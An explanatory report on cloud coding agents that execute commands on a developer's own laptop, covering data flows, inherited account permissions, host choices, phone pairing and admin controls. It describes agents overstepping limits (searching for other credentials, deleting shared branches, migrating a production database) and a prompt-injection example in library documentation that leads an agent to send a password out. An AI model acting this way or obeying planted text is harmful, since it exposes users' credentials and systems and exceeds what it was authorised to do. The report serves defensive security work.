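# Cloud coding agents that act on a developer's own machine: permissions and risks

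## How a cloud agent acts on a local machine

A cloud coding agent is a program that writes and changes software using a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that runs on a company's servers. A developer types a request in ordinary words, and the agent searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it has a result. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's Cloud Agents all work this way.

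The commands often run on a temporary computer in a data centre, which holds a copy of the code and little else. But all three companies also let the commands run on the developer's own laptop, which also holds the developer's files, saved logins and connections to other systems. The laptop is then the host, the computer that runs the model's commands.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so ordinary software has to open files and run programs for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is OpenAI's account of how the two work together. The software sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a few facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or issues a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to do one thing, such as read a file or run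 a command. The software carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which answers again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first issues a tool call for the shell command that prints the file. The software runs the command and sends the README's text back to the model in the next prompt.

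A coding agent can act on a machine with little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small agent that Valente built for teaching and research. Its entire loop takes up 18 lines of Python in a program of 1,471 lines. Using gpt-5.4-mini, a modest commercial model, Ark solved 8 of the 10 maintenance tasks that Valente set it. Commercial agents are far larger, but in them too, the model picks the action and conventional code executes it.

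Models also keep no memory between requests, so the software has to supply the history every time. Bolin writes that Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Once the agent has read a file, that file is in every later request too. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost at this point. A developer who began with "stay away from the production database" can't be sure that the instruction is still there three hours later. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session.

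### A failing payment test

In a hypothetical case, a developer is on a train with only a phone. Their laptop is switched on at home and holds the repository (the folder of code and its change history) for an online shop. One test of the payment code is failing. The same folder has a settings file with the address of the production database, the live one with real customers' orders. The address is in a common one-line format that includes a user name and password.

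The laptop also holds an SSH key, a file that lets anyone who has it log in to the company's other computers. It has a command-line tool for managing the company's cloud servers, and the developer has been logged in to it since last week. The password, the key and the saved login are all credentials, which let whoever holds them act on the systems they belong to.

From the train, the developer types: "The payment test is failing, please fix it."

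### The loop in the cloud, a worker on the laptop

Cursor offers one way to get that request to the laptop, and its *My Machines* describes the setup. The developer installs Cursor's command-line program, signs in, and starts a worker, a small program that executes tool calls from the cloud. The worker opens an outbound connection to Cursor and receives tool calls over it, so the developer doesn't have to open a port in the firewall. The laptop then appears in Cursor's menu of places to run a task. By default the worker stays connected until someone stops it, so a worker started on Monday for one job can still receive tool calls on Thursday.

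Cursor's servers run the loop and the model. The laptop only executes. For the payment test, the first few tool calls might go like this:

1. Run the payment test. The command comes down from Cursor. The worker runs it and sends up whatever the terminal printed, which will include the failure message, some file names and line numbers, and perhaps some of the data in the test.
2. Search the code for the function that failed. The search happens on the laptop. The matching lines go up and the rest of the repository doesn't.
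3. Read the payment file. Its full text goes up.
4. Read the settings file. The failure message contained a database error, so this is a reasonable place to look. The production address goes up, with the user name and password in it.
5. Edit the payment file. The new text comes down, and a diff (a listing of the changed lines) goes up.
6. Run the test again. The command comes down, the output goes up, and if the test passes the model writes a closing message, which Cursor delivers to the phone.

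This is the sequence Anthropic gives for a request to fix failing tests, except for the fourth step, which is invented but ordinary. By the end, a production password is on a vendor's servers, even though no one attacked the system and the agent did only what a human colleague would have done.

Some traffic does not pass through Cursor. If the payment test contacts a database, the laptop connects to that database directly over its own network connection. Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines*, which covers this arrangement and its equivalent for company-owned fleets, says that most of the settings a team has made for Cursor's hosted agents do not carry over. For example, the network restrictions do not apply on a laptop, so the laptop's own firewall or proxy has to restrict traffic. A My Machines worker uses the existing copy of the code, without making a fresh one or switching branches, so the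 agent edits on top of any half-finished changes the developer left in the folder.

### The agent on the laptop, steered from a phone

Claude Code and Codex run the loop on the laptop itself. With Claude Code's Remote Control feature, the developer starts the agent program in the project folder before leaving home. The program registers with Anthropic's servers and keeps checking them for work. The servers relay messages between the laptop and the developer's other devices, so the developer can open the session on a phone and type the request there. The program on the laptop then builds the prompt, sends it to the model (also on Anthropic's servers), gets a tool call back and carries it out. If the laptop sleeps, the session stalls until the laptop wakes and it reconnects. If someone closes the program, the session goes offline until the developer brings it back.

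Codex has nearly the same design. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the phone sends prompts, approvals and follow-up messages, while the connected computer supplies the files, shell, credentials and permission settings. A relay keeps the computer reachable without exposing it to the open internet. OpenAI launched the feature for Macs in May 2026, and its later guide, *Working on your phone*, also covers PCs. Ricouard (2026), in *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering*, calls the phone a "control plane" that the developer uses to choose a folder, redirect the work or approve a command, while the computer at home does the rest.

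Under this arrangement the payment test produces the same tool calls, but its output goes both to the model, as part of the next prompt, and through the relay to the developer on the train. If the agent is Codex, which resends the conversation with each step, it also resends the contents of the settings file each time until the software summarises the conversation.

Developers can easily lose track of which computer an agent is working on, and a command that would be harmless on a disposable cloud computer can do real damage on the developer's own machine. Claude Code's hosted sessions and its Remote Control sessions appear in the same app, where, according to Anthropic, the ones running on the developer's machine have a computer icon with a green dot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* distinguishes Remote, which reaches a task on the developer's desktop, from Codex Cloud, which runs tasks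 on computers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's phone app gives access to both.

A developer can also skip these products and write a short script that sends prompts to a hosted model through its API, runs whatever commands the model requests and returns the output, as Ark does. Anthropic's software development kit runs the same loop as Claude Code inside the developer's own program.

### What leaves the laptop and what stays

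The vendors are fairly open about the data flow. The table draws on material from Cursor and Anthropic, and on OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), which announced the phone feature.

| Arrangement | Leaves the laptop | Stays on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor My Machines | File contents, terminal output, diffs, screenshots, results from local add-on tools, routing data | The full copy of the code, the build cache, locally stored credentials |
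| Claude Code Remote Control | Prompts, including the tool results in them; a transcript of messages, replies and tool activity | Execution of commands, access to the file system |
| Codex remote connections | Prompts to the model; screenshots, terminal output, diffs, test results and approval requests for the phone; session state | Files, credentials, permissions, local set-up |

The right-hand column is true in the limited sense that the vendor does not copy the whole disk or collect the SSH key during setup. But anything that a tool call reads or prints moves to the left-hand column, whatever kind of file it came from. Cursor therefore tells its users to keep secrets out of tool output and out of "artifacts", which are the screenshots, videos and log references that the worker uploads to appear next to a proposed change. Cursor's quick-start guide names one storage address to block to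 stop these uploads, but its fuller documentation names two and warns that blocking only the one in the quick-start guide doesn't stop them.

While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the session transcript on its servers to keep the phone and laptop in sync. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists retention periods of 30 days as standard for business customers, 30 days for individual subscribers who do not let Anthropic train on their data, and five years for those who do. Claude Code also keeps its own transcripts on the laptop, in plain text, for 30 days by default. After step 4, the production password may therefore be in two places on the laptop, and the developer probably knows about only one. OpenAI is less specific, and states in its help pages that the cloud may hold messages and task context even when the work runs locally.

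### Why the agent can do whatever the developer can

A credential that never leaves the laptop still works on the laptop. For most purposes this matters more than the data flow.

Operating systems grant access by user account. A program runs as the account that started it, and each time the program tries to open a file, the system checks what that account may do. The check is the same whether a person typed the command or a model proposed it. So if the developer starts the worker, the worker can read the SSH key, just as the developer's text editor can. The agent doesn't need to find a key to use the cloud command-line tool, because the tool uses its saved login.

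Anthropic writes in its guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Cursor's My Machines worker uses the machine's own credentials. Cursor also has an optional feature for Linux workers, off by default, that gives anyone who can open the agent a live view of its files and a terminal, both with the full rights of the account that runs the worker. The agent's owner has this access, as do teammates if an administrator has allowed sharing.

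In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. But Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can. Remote Control adds no isolation of its own. A developer who wants the operating system to restrict what commands can access has to turn on a sandbox separately.

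A journalist's test gives some idea of how far ordinary access reaches. For TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone*, the tester used a phone to have Codex look through the Downloads folder of a connected computer, then asked whether anything there was of concern. Codex found bank statements and a picture of a driving licence. It was doing what the tester had asked, and it could read these files because the account could open them, even though they had nothing to do with programming.

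Inherited authority is also much of the attraction. Cursor recommends My Machines to people who want to reuse an existing set-up rather than rebuild it in the cloud, and Ricouard suggests sending each task to whichever machine has the right code, credentials and operating system. An agent with no access to the shop's test database could not run the payment test. But the task needs only the code and a test database, while the account also gives the agent the production password, the SSH key and control of the company's cloud servers. In both arrangements, the agent keeps all of this access unless someone restricts it to what the task needs.

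### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a feature in which a separate reviewer model, instead of a person, approves or blocks an agent's actions. The paper begins with four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An agent overreaches when it understands the user's goal and acts to serve it, but goes further than the user authorised. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and keeps an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent hit a login error and started searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials that might work. In another, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server. In a third, an agent tried to run migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, against a production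 database. In the payment case, the test might fail because the test database is missing a column. An overreaching agent that couldn't get the change to work there might then apply it to the production database, using the password from the settings file.

A mistake can lead to the same command. The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test one. If the address in the settings file doesn't contain the word "production", the agent might assume it belongs to the test database and run the migration. Mistakes and overreach are not always easy to tell apart. In another incident, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent may have been mistaken about whose job it was, or it may have overreached by acting on a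 guess.

Prompt injection involves an attacker. Anthropic defines it as an attempt to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. The attacker puts the text somewhere the agent is likely to read it, such as a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. This can work because the agent loop sends the model the user's request and the contents of every file the agent has opened in one long prompt. The software labels the parts, marking tool results as such, but the labels are just more input and don't prevent the model from following instructions in the wrong part. In the payment case, the attacker might publish a code library that the shop uses, with a line in its documentation instructing agents to post the project's settings file to a web address "for validation". The agent opens the documentation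 while looking into the error, and its next tool call sends the password to that address.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. "We don't currently see this in practice," Anthropic wrote, adding that it evaluates every model for it before release. This is the company's judgement of its own models as of March 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since. The incident log shows that overreach happens in real work, at a company whose engineers know these tools well. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the incidents came from, so the log can't be used to estimate how often overreach happens.

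The four causes call for different kinds of prevention. A clearer name for the production database would help prevent an honest mistake, but not an attack. However, a migration against the production database is the same command whatever caused it, and the worker or the agent program will run it with the developer's full authority. Anthropic's approach blocks the action in all four cases without first determining the cause.

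## Choosing between a cloud container, a separate machine and the developer's laptop

An agent can use whatever its host gives it access to, so the choice of host determines much of what can go wrong. If the production password isn't on the machine, the agent can't leak it or try it on a database. The agent can run on a temporary computer that the vendor creates for one task and then deletes, on a separate machine that the developer or the company sets aside for agents, or on the laptop that the developer uses every day.

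In OpenAI's Codex cloud, the temporary computer is a container, a closed-off set of files and programs that shares the core of its operating system with other containers. Cursor and Anthropic use virtual machines, which behave like complete computers. Containers and virtual machines can count as one option when choosing a host.

| | Disposable cloud container | Separate machine or virtual machine | Everyday laptop |
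|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | A copy of the repository, plus any credentials and network addresses the team has added | Whatever the owner has put on the machine, and the network it sits on | Everything the developer's account can open, including personal files, saved logins and the home or office network |
| What it lacks for the task | Changes and test data that exist only on the laptop; sometimes memory, special hardware or a route to internal services | Anything the owner hasn't installed; the developer's latest edits | Usually nothing, but it has to stay awake and online |
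| Possible damage | Leaked code or credentials; bad changes sent to the shared repository; harm to any outside system it can reach | The same, plus leftovers that spoil the next task | All of this, plus lost personal files and unfinished work, and changes to production under the developer's own logins |
| Who maintains it | The vendor, once the team has configured it | The developer or the company | The developer |

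These are typical cases, but a host's location doesn't guarantee them. The hosting company Railway rents out cloud machines that keep their disk between runs. Each agent on them runs "signed in as you", with command-line tools already logged in, so it has much of the authority it would have on the laptop. Docker's *Manage credentials*, by contrast, describes a sandbox on the laptop where the agent sees only a placeholder for the key, and a program outside the sandbox adds the real one to outgoing requests.

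### What a cloud container starts with

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh Linux machine with about four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The machine includes the common programming languages and two database programs, PostgreSQL and Redis. It doesn't include the developer's personal settings, locally installed add-ons or saved logins, and company logins that need a browser don't work.

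The code normally comes from GitHub, a service that hosts shared copies of repositories. The agent gets the last version that someone pushed (uploaded) there, without any edits that exist only on the laptop. If the repository isn't on GitHub, or Anthropic's GitHub app isn't installed on it, a developer at the laptop can have Claude Code upload the local copy.

That upload can include credentials. On Mac and Linux, Anthropic leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, but on Windows it uploads uncommitted changes to any tracked file. Anthropic also tries to upload the full change history, which can include a password that someone committed last year and then deleted.

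### Set-up and agent phases in Codex cloud

Some tasks need a credential only at the beginning, for example to download a library from the company's private store. OpenAI designed Codex cloud around this. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* together give the sequence:

1. Codex creates a container and copies in the repository at the chosen branch.
2. A set-up script installs the libraries and tools. It has internet access and can read any secrets the team has stored for this environment.
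3. Codex removes the secrets.
4. The agent starts. It edits files and runs tests with no internet access, unless the team has turned access on for this environment.
5. The agent presents its answer and a diff, which the developer can turn into a proposed change.

During set-up, the container has secrets and internet access, but no model is choosing the commands. It loses both before the agent phase, when a model reads text that may contain an attacker's instructions. An attacker who misleads the model therefore has little to steal and no obvious way to send it out. If a team turns internet access on, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends allowing only the sites the task needs, and lists theft of code and secrets among the risks.

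The separation does not fully protect secrets. Installing a library can run the library's own code, so a malicious library could take a secret during set-up. A script might also write a secret to a file. OpenAI describes removing secrets from the environment but does not mention searching the disk for copies. Codex keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks, and business customers share it with every colleague who has access to the environment, so a copy left on the disk could reach other people's tasks.

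Environment variables are named values that any program in the container can read. They are a larger exception because they stay for the whole task. If a team stores a database password as an environment variable instead of a secret, the agent can read it.

Some teams will be tempted to do that. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user explains that their program calls outside services whenever it runs, so it needs its keys after set-up too. The payment test could have the same problem if it contacts a payment company's test service. The team would then have to turn on internet access and give the agent a key, preferably one that works only with test payments.

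Default internet access varies between cloud containers, even within one company. OpenAI leaves outgoing access on by default in the sandboxes it rents to developers who build products on its agents. Cursor does the same for its hosted agents. Anthropic by default allows a standard list of sites, mostly for downloading code. A developer can't assume that another vendor's container is offline just because Codex's agent phase is.

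### Where the vendors advise running the agent

Cursor sells both arrangements and recommends its own cloud for most teams. Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run* puts the share of customers whose requirements it covers at over 80%. The figure is about whether the product fits their needs, so it is no evidence of fewer accidents. Cursor takes a team through these questions before sending it to a self-managed machine:

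- Does a written policy require the code and the commands to stay inside the company's own network?
- Do agents need internal services that a cloud machine can't reach even through a private connection?
- Does the work need an unusual operating system, special hardware, or a large repository kept permanently on a local disk?

Needing access to a private network is not enough reason to rule out a cloud container, because Cursor can connect its hosted machines to most such networks and suggests trying that first. But the connection also widens what the agent can reach. If the production database accepts connections from anywhere on the company network, an agent in a cloud container on that network can connect to it too.

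Cursor also suggests My Machines for a one-off repository that depends on local state. It says the developer is then responsible for credentials, network access, uptime, disk space, and cleaning the machine between runs. Cleaning is easy to neglect, and an agent that starts with files left over from an earlier task may run the tests with the wrong library. Cursor does this work for its hosted agents, and the price includes the machine.

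Cursor's *Security overview* describes the risk of its cloud agents as different from a laptop's, "not a worse one". It argues that an isolated machine with few permissions and a restricted network can be more locked down than a laptop, which usually has full internet access and high privileges. That is true of a restricted cloud machine, but the restrictions are optional. By default, Cursor's hosted agents have internet access and run terminal commands without asking for approval, so an agent that follows planted instructions could send the code to an outside address. Cursor also keeps disk snapshots, which include the code, until 90 days after their last use, and customers can't delete them sooner.

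Vendors of other products give similar advice. OpenAI's *Architecture* tells companies building on its agents to connect their own machines when they need their own infrastructure, private network or custom software. *CoCo CLI cloud sandbox*, from the data company Snowflake, recommends local mode for work that depends on local files, tools or credentials, and cloud mode for keeping commands off the developer's machine.

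Some projects are easier to run outside a cloud container. OpenAI suggests that developers who can't get their project working in Codex cloud run the agent locally, on a separate development machine or on their company's test servers. Anthropic directs those who need more memory or disk space to Remote Control on their own hardware. Both suggestions are technically reasonable, but projects that are hard to set up elsewhere often have many local connections and saved logins. A developer who follows the advice without thinking about credentials may move the agent to the machine where a mistake would do the most damage.

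A separate machine is often the better fallback, provided its owner keeps few files and credentials on it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated virtual machines, outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and separate environments for users who must not share data. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker machine, where the agent's tool calls could read it. A developer who copies their whole home folder to the new machine, including the SSH key, gains very little protection because the agent could still reach those files.

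### The Codex flaw that exposed GitHub tokens

A cloud container can still expose a user's credentials. On 30 March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust disclosed such a flaw in Codex, which SiliconANGLE covered the same day in *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). Codex gave its containers GitHub tokens, which are temporary credentials for fetching the code and acting on the user's behalf. Because Codex handled branch names unsafely, someone who could name a branch in a shared repository could obtain a token.

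BeyondTrust reported the flaw to OpenAI on 16 December 2025, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. OpenAI issued a first fix on 23 December. By 30 January 2026 it had strengthened the protections and reduced what the tokens could access, and on 5 February it rated the flaw "Critical Priority 1". The repair was therefore complete two months before the public learned of the flaw. Hackread describes a demonstration by researchers and does not report any thefts from customers.

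An attacker could steal the token without breaking out of the container, because the token was inside it. The tokens expired quickly, but SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* reports that they carried broad permissions by default. The two-phase design didn't protect the token either, because it was exposed while Codex was fetching the code, before the agent phase began. None of the four causes on Anthropic's list was involved, because the bug was in the ordinary software around the model.

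Even so, the laptop is not the safer host. The same researchers found that Codex keeps sensitive login data in a file on the user's computer. On the laptop in the payment example, a comparable flaw could expose the SSH key, the cloud login and the production password. The flaw in the container exposed GitHub access, which is a narrower loss but still serious for a company whose main asset is its code.

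SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* quotes BeyondTrust's conclusion that companies should treat agents' containers "with the same rigor as any other application security boundary". In practice, that means keeping valuable credentials outside the container. In Anthropic's hosted sessions, the machine has only a limited stand-in for the user's GitHub credential. A proxy outside the machine checks each request and substitutes the real credential. The proxy accepts uploads only to the session's current branch, and Anthropic limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. A bug like the one in Codex should therefore give an attacker much less access there, although the proxy can have bugs too.

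In July 2026 Anthropic still had no secrets store for other services in these sessions. It has since added "network secrets". Anthropic similarly attaches the key to a request after the request has left the machine, and only for sites the user has listed. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse. If the key belongs to the shop's live payment account, the agent can't read it but may still be able to use it to refund a customer.

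### The payment test on each host

For the developer on the train, a cloud container is the best choice if GitHub has the failing code and the test can run on made-up orders. The developer can start the session from the phone even if the laptop is asleep. In a Claude Code session, the agent can start the PostgreSQL database that comes with the container, create the shop's tables, run the test and add a column if one is missing. A wrong migration would break a database that nobody needs, and the SSH key and the cloud login stay on the laptop at home.

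The developer should first check whether the settings file is in the repository, which they can do on GitHub from the phone. Many teams keep such files out of it, in which case the copy in the cloud won't have the file. If someone committed it, the cloud copy will include the production password, and an agent in a container with open internet access could use it. In that case the company should change the password, because deleting the file from the latest version leaves the password in the history.

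A separate machine makes sense if the test depends on something that a cloud container can't reach, such as a payment company's test service that accepts connections only from the office. The machine would hold the repository and a login for the test service, and have no route to production. A developer on a train is unlikely to set one up to fix a single test, but a team that sends agents this kind of work every week could set one up in advance. The developer could then select it from the phone as easily as they could select the laptop.

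The laptop is the right host when the problem exists only there. For example, the developer may not have pushed this morning's changes to the payment code, or the laptop's test database may be missing a migration from last month. In the second case, a cloud agent would build a fresh database from the repository, the test would pass, and the agent would have nothing to fix. Only an agent on the laptop could find the fault, but it would be working on the same machine as the production password while the developer watched from a phone. Unless the developer has already restricted what the agent can reach, the failing test can probably wait until they get home.

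## Connecting the machine and deciding who may give orders

The vendor's servers must link a host to an account before the host can take requests from a phone. After that, anyone who can act as that account can send the host work and so run commands on the laptop.

### From login to a paired phone

The developer first signs in on the laptop. Anthropic's Remote Control requires a full sign-in to a Claude account and doesn't accept API keys (fixed strings that programs use to call a model) or the long-lived tokens that developers create for scripts. Cursor is less strict and lets a worker start from a browser login, a personal API key or a short-lived token made for one user. In each case, the worker belongs to the developer's account.

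The laptop then registers. Claude Code shows a prompt asking whether the developer trusts the folder and, the first time, whether to enable Remote Control. It saves the answer about trust, except in the home folder, where the prompt appears at every start. Cursor's worker registers the URLs of the repositories in its folders, and a name if the developer provides one. Cursor later uses these to match requests to machines.

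The program on the laptop now opens its outbound connection to the vendor over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use.

The vendors differ most in how they connect the phone. For OpenAI's Codex, the developer starts at the laptop, scans the QR code it displays with the phone, confirms that the phone uses the same account and workspace, and completes any second login step the account requires. OpenAI's release notes of 25 June 2026, summarised in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), describe the pairing as one-to-one, so pairing a phone with the laptop shouldn't also connect it to a desktop at the office. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex Remote GA* that early users' connections carried over if they had been used since 8 June, but older ones needed a new scan.

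Claude Code also displays a QR code, but only as a shortcut to the session. By default, the developer can pick the laptop's session from a list in the Claude app on any phone signed in to the same account. Cursor also uses the account to connect devices. In a Cursor forum thread, *Remote control between Mac and iPhone is not working*, the advice is to use the same account on both devices and to check that Cursor's cloud can reach the repository's online copy.

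Once connected, the programs identify themselves with short-lived credentials. Anthropic uses several, each with a single purpose and its own expiry. Codex used to send long-lived ChatGPT tokens over its remote-control connections but switched to short-lived ones in version 0.136, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Remote Control and Mobile Pairing*. A thief who copies such a credential from the connection can't use it for long, or to access the rest of the account. But the laptop also has to store a longer-lasting credential, or the developer would need to sign in again every time a short-lived one expired.

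### What an outbound-only link stops

A program that accepts connections from the internet listens on a port, a numbered entrance to the computer. Strangers scan the internet for open ports, and if they found an agent listening on one with a weak login or none, they could run commands on the machine. An outbound-only link opens no such port, and the home router can keep blocking incoming connections. Developers who connect Codex to a remote server over SSH have to prevent this exposure themselves, and OpenAI tells them to use a VPN (a private, encrypted network) rather than expose the agent's server process to the internet.

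The link doesn't protect the laptop from an intruder who has access to the developer's account. The intruder's requests arrive through the same connection as the developer's, so the laptop can't tell them apart. In the payment case, the intruder could type "show me the settings file". Approval prompts may not help much, because the vendors deliver them to the phone app, where the intruder could approve their own commands. Claude Code has one small restriction on input from a phone. A line that starts with an exclamation mark runs directly as a shell command when typed at the laptop, but goes to the model as an ordinary message when sent from a phone. The intruder would then have to get the model to run the command, and it might refuse.

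An attacker who compromised the vendor's relay server might be able to read sessions and insert messages. The connection encrypts traffic between each device and the vendor, so outsiders on the train's Wi-Fi can't read it, but that encryption ends at the server. For Codex, Vaughan notes that OpenAI calls its relay secure without specifying whether the traffic is readable there. OpenAI has since added end-to-end encryption to part of the system, so that only the two ends can read the traffic. However, the release note quoted in *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (Vaughan, 2026) is about "remote executors" and doesn't mention phones.

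Remodex, an independent open-source iPhone app for controlling Codex, encrypts the phone's connection end to end. As Vaughan describes it:

1. The Mac displays a QR code containing its public key, which others can use to check messages that the Mac has signed.
2. The phone and the Mac exchange fresh, temporary keys.
3. The Mac signs a record of the exchange, and the phone checks the signature against the key from the QR code. The phone then signs in turn.
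4. Both devices calculate the same secret keys and use them to encrypt everything that follows.

The phone got the Mac's key from the screen and not through the relay, so the relay can't pose as the Mac. It also can't read the messages it passes on. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust the relay, but the model still runs on OpenAI's servers and chooses the tool calls. In Cursor's arrangement, the whole agent loop runs in the cloud, so an attacker who controlled it could send commands to the worker without involving the phone. Such a break-in would be far harder than stealing one developer's login, and for most developers a stolen login is the more pressing worry.

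### Trusted Devices and OpenAI's pairing rules

Anthropic's Trusted Devices feature, still in beta, protects against stolen logins. It is off by default. Individual subscribers can turn it on for themselves. In a company, an Owner (Anthropic's term for a top-level administrator) can turn it on for everyone, but not for just one team or project.

With the setting on, anyone who wants to view or steer a Remote Control session needs an enrolled device and a sign-in no more than 18 hours old. Each phone or browser enrols with its own credential, and Anthropic offers enrolment only shortly after a full sign-in. The laptop gets its credential when the developer signs in to Claude Code there. A thief who copied a browser's login data last week would have neither an enrolled device nor a recent sign-in. After 18 hours, the developer renews the sign-in with a face or fingerprint check or a passkey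 (a sign-in key stored on a device).

Sessions that are already running when someone turns on the setting continue without the device check until they end. If the developer turns it on from the train after hearing about a stolen password, the session at home stays as exposed as before, so they have to end it and start a new one.

Someone who takes the developer's unlocked phone within the 18 hours faces no further check. The enrolment steps that Anthropic describes don't include approval from a device already on the list, so an attacker who can complete a full sign-in, including the second factor, could probably enrol their own device. Trusted Devices therefore protects better against stolen login data than against a complete takeover of the account.

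OpenAI does its check when the user pairs a phone. The QR code appears on the laptop's screen, so a stolen password alone shouldn't be enough to add a phone. OpenAI tells users to pair a phone once, and its instructions set no regular deadline for signing in again, such as Anthropic's 18 hours. Ricouard lists an optional lock for Codex on the phone among the app's smaller features. The lock uses Face ID or the device passcode and should help if someone picks up a phone that is already unlocked. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns users to pair only devices they own and trust.

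A newer pairing method needs more caution. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.21* (2026) lists a command that prints a short-lived pairing code to type in by hand. Vaughan suggests reading such a code to a colleague so they can take over a code review. OpenAI's set-up guide requires the same account on both devices, so the colleague would presumably also need the developer's login, which is unsafe to share. A caller pretending to be from the IT department could also ask for the code.

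### Switches for a whole organisation

Some companies want to block or restrict remote sessions on their laptops. All three vendors provide administrator settings for this, as does GitHub for Copilot, its coding agent. GitHub's *Limit remote control to managed devices* (2026) announced a setting that restricts which devices may host remote sessions.

| Vendor | Switch for the organisation | Control over individual machines or people |
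|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Remote Control is off on Team and Enterprise plans until an Owner turns it on | A device setting blocks it on one machine; Enterprise roles can withhold it from particular people |
| OpenAI | An administrator may have to enable Remote Control for the workspace | Each host has its own "Allow other devices to connect" setting |
| Cursor | "Allow Personal Machines" and "Allow Self-Hosted Machines"; either one lets members connect their own machines | The member decides whether to start a worker |
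| GitHub | A policy controls whether remote control is available to users | A device setting can require authorisation through the company's login |

Anthropic's organisation switch applies only to the company's accounts, so a company that relies on it alone may miss an employee who uses a personal subscription on a work laptop. Anthropic's device setting applies to the laptop no matter who has signed in. An open Claude Code session fetches the company's policy only about once an hour, so changes take time to arrive.

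Cursor has two switches that control whether agents can access members' machines, and both must be off to block access. Its help pages list only "Allow Self-Hosted Machines", while its fuller documentation lists both. An administrator who follows the help pages might turn off that one switch and wrongly assume that nobody can connect a laptop.

### Requests from Slack, GitHub and Linear

Cursor's worker can also take requests from outside Cursor's apps. A developer can mention Cursor in a Slack message or GitHub comment, or write the request in an issue in Linear, a task tracker, and name the machine that should do the work. For example, a developer on a train might write in Slack, "@Cursor worker=home-laptop fix the payment test".

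Cursor runs the request on that laptop only if three conditions hold:

- The machine belongs to the Cursor user who made the request.
- The machine's name matches the name in the request.
- The machine has registered the repository that the request is about.

On GitHub, Cursor must also recognise the person as a trusted commenter on the repository. A colleague who types the name of the developer's laptop gets an error, and Cursor doesn't send the job to another machine instead.

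The repository condition can reject a legitimate request. In Slack, Cursor uses the repository named in the message, or else the channel's default, then the user's, then the team's. If the message names no repository and the channel's default is the company's marketing website, Cursor refuses to run the payment request on a laptop that has registered only the shop. This keeps the agent from making the change in the wrong code, but the worker can still open any file that the developer's account can.

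Cursor identifies the person through their linked accounts, so anyone who takes over the developer's Slack account may be able to start work on the laptop without the Cursor password. The conditions also don't cover where any instructions in the surrounding text came from. If the developer asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on GitHub, the agent will probably read the report, and a prompt injection in it would reach the agent as part of the developer's request.

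Anthropic's Channels feature similarly forwards messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage into a session, and another feature lets Claude sessions on different machines message each other. Each connection gives one more account or program a way to influence what happens on the developer's laptop.

Cursor's Team Pools, groups of machines that a company shares among its staff, have looser rules: any member's request can go to any available machine. For public repositories on GitHub, Cursor lets only owners and collaborators send work to the pool, and runs other people's requests on its own machines. But this restriction doesn't apply to teams that require self-hosted machines for every run, so a company that chooses that requirement for security might unintentionally let less trusted people's requests run on its own hardware.

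Access to a running agent can amount to access to the computer. Cursor's live workspace, an optional terminal on Linux workers, has the full rights of the worker's account, and teammates can open it if an administrator has turned on "Allow VM sharing". Teammates type commands there directly, so they can reach the SSH key without going through the model or an approval prompt. Tasks defined in the repository can also run as soon as someone opens the workspace. To turn the live workspace off, the developer has to restart the worker without the option that enabled it.

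### The codexui-android theft

Developers can also lose control of an account by installing a tool that promises remote control. Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, describes one such tool, codexui-android, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*. It let people operate Codex through a web page while secretly stealing their login tokens. It worked well enough to reach 27,000 downloads a week on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2026) put the figure at over 29,000 and found the package still available in June. Neither source gives the number of stolen logins, and downloads are a poor guide to it because one person or automated system can download a package many times.

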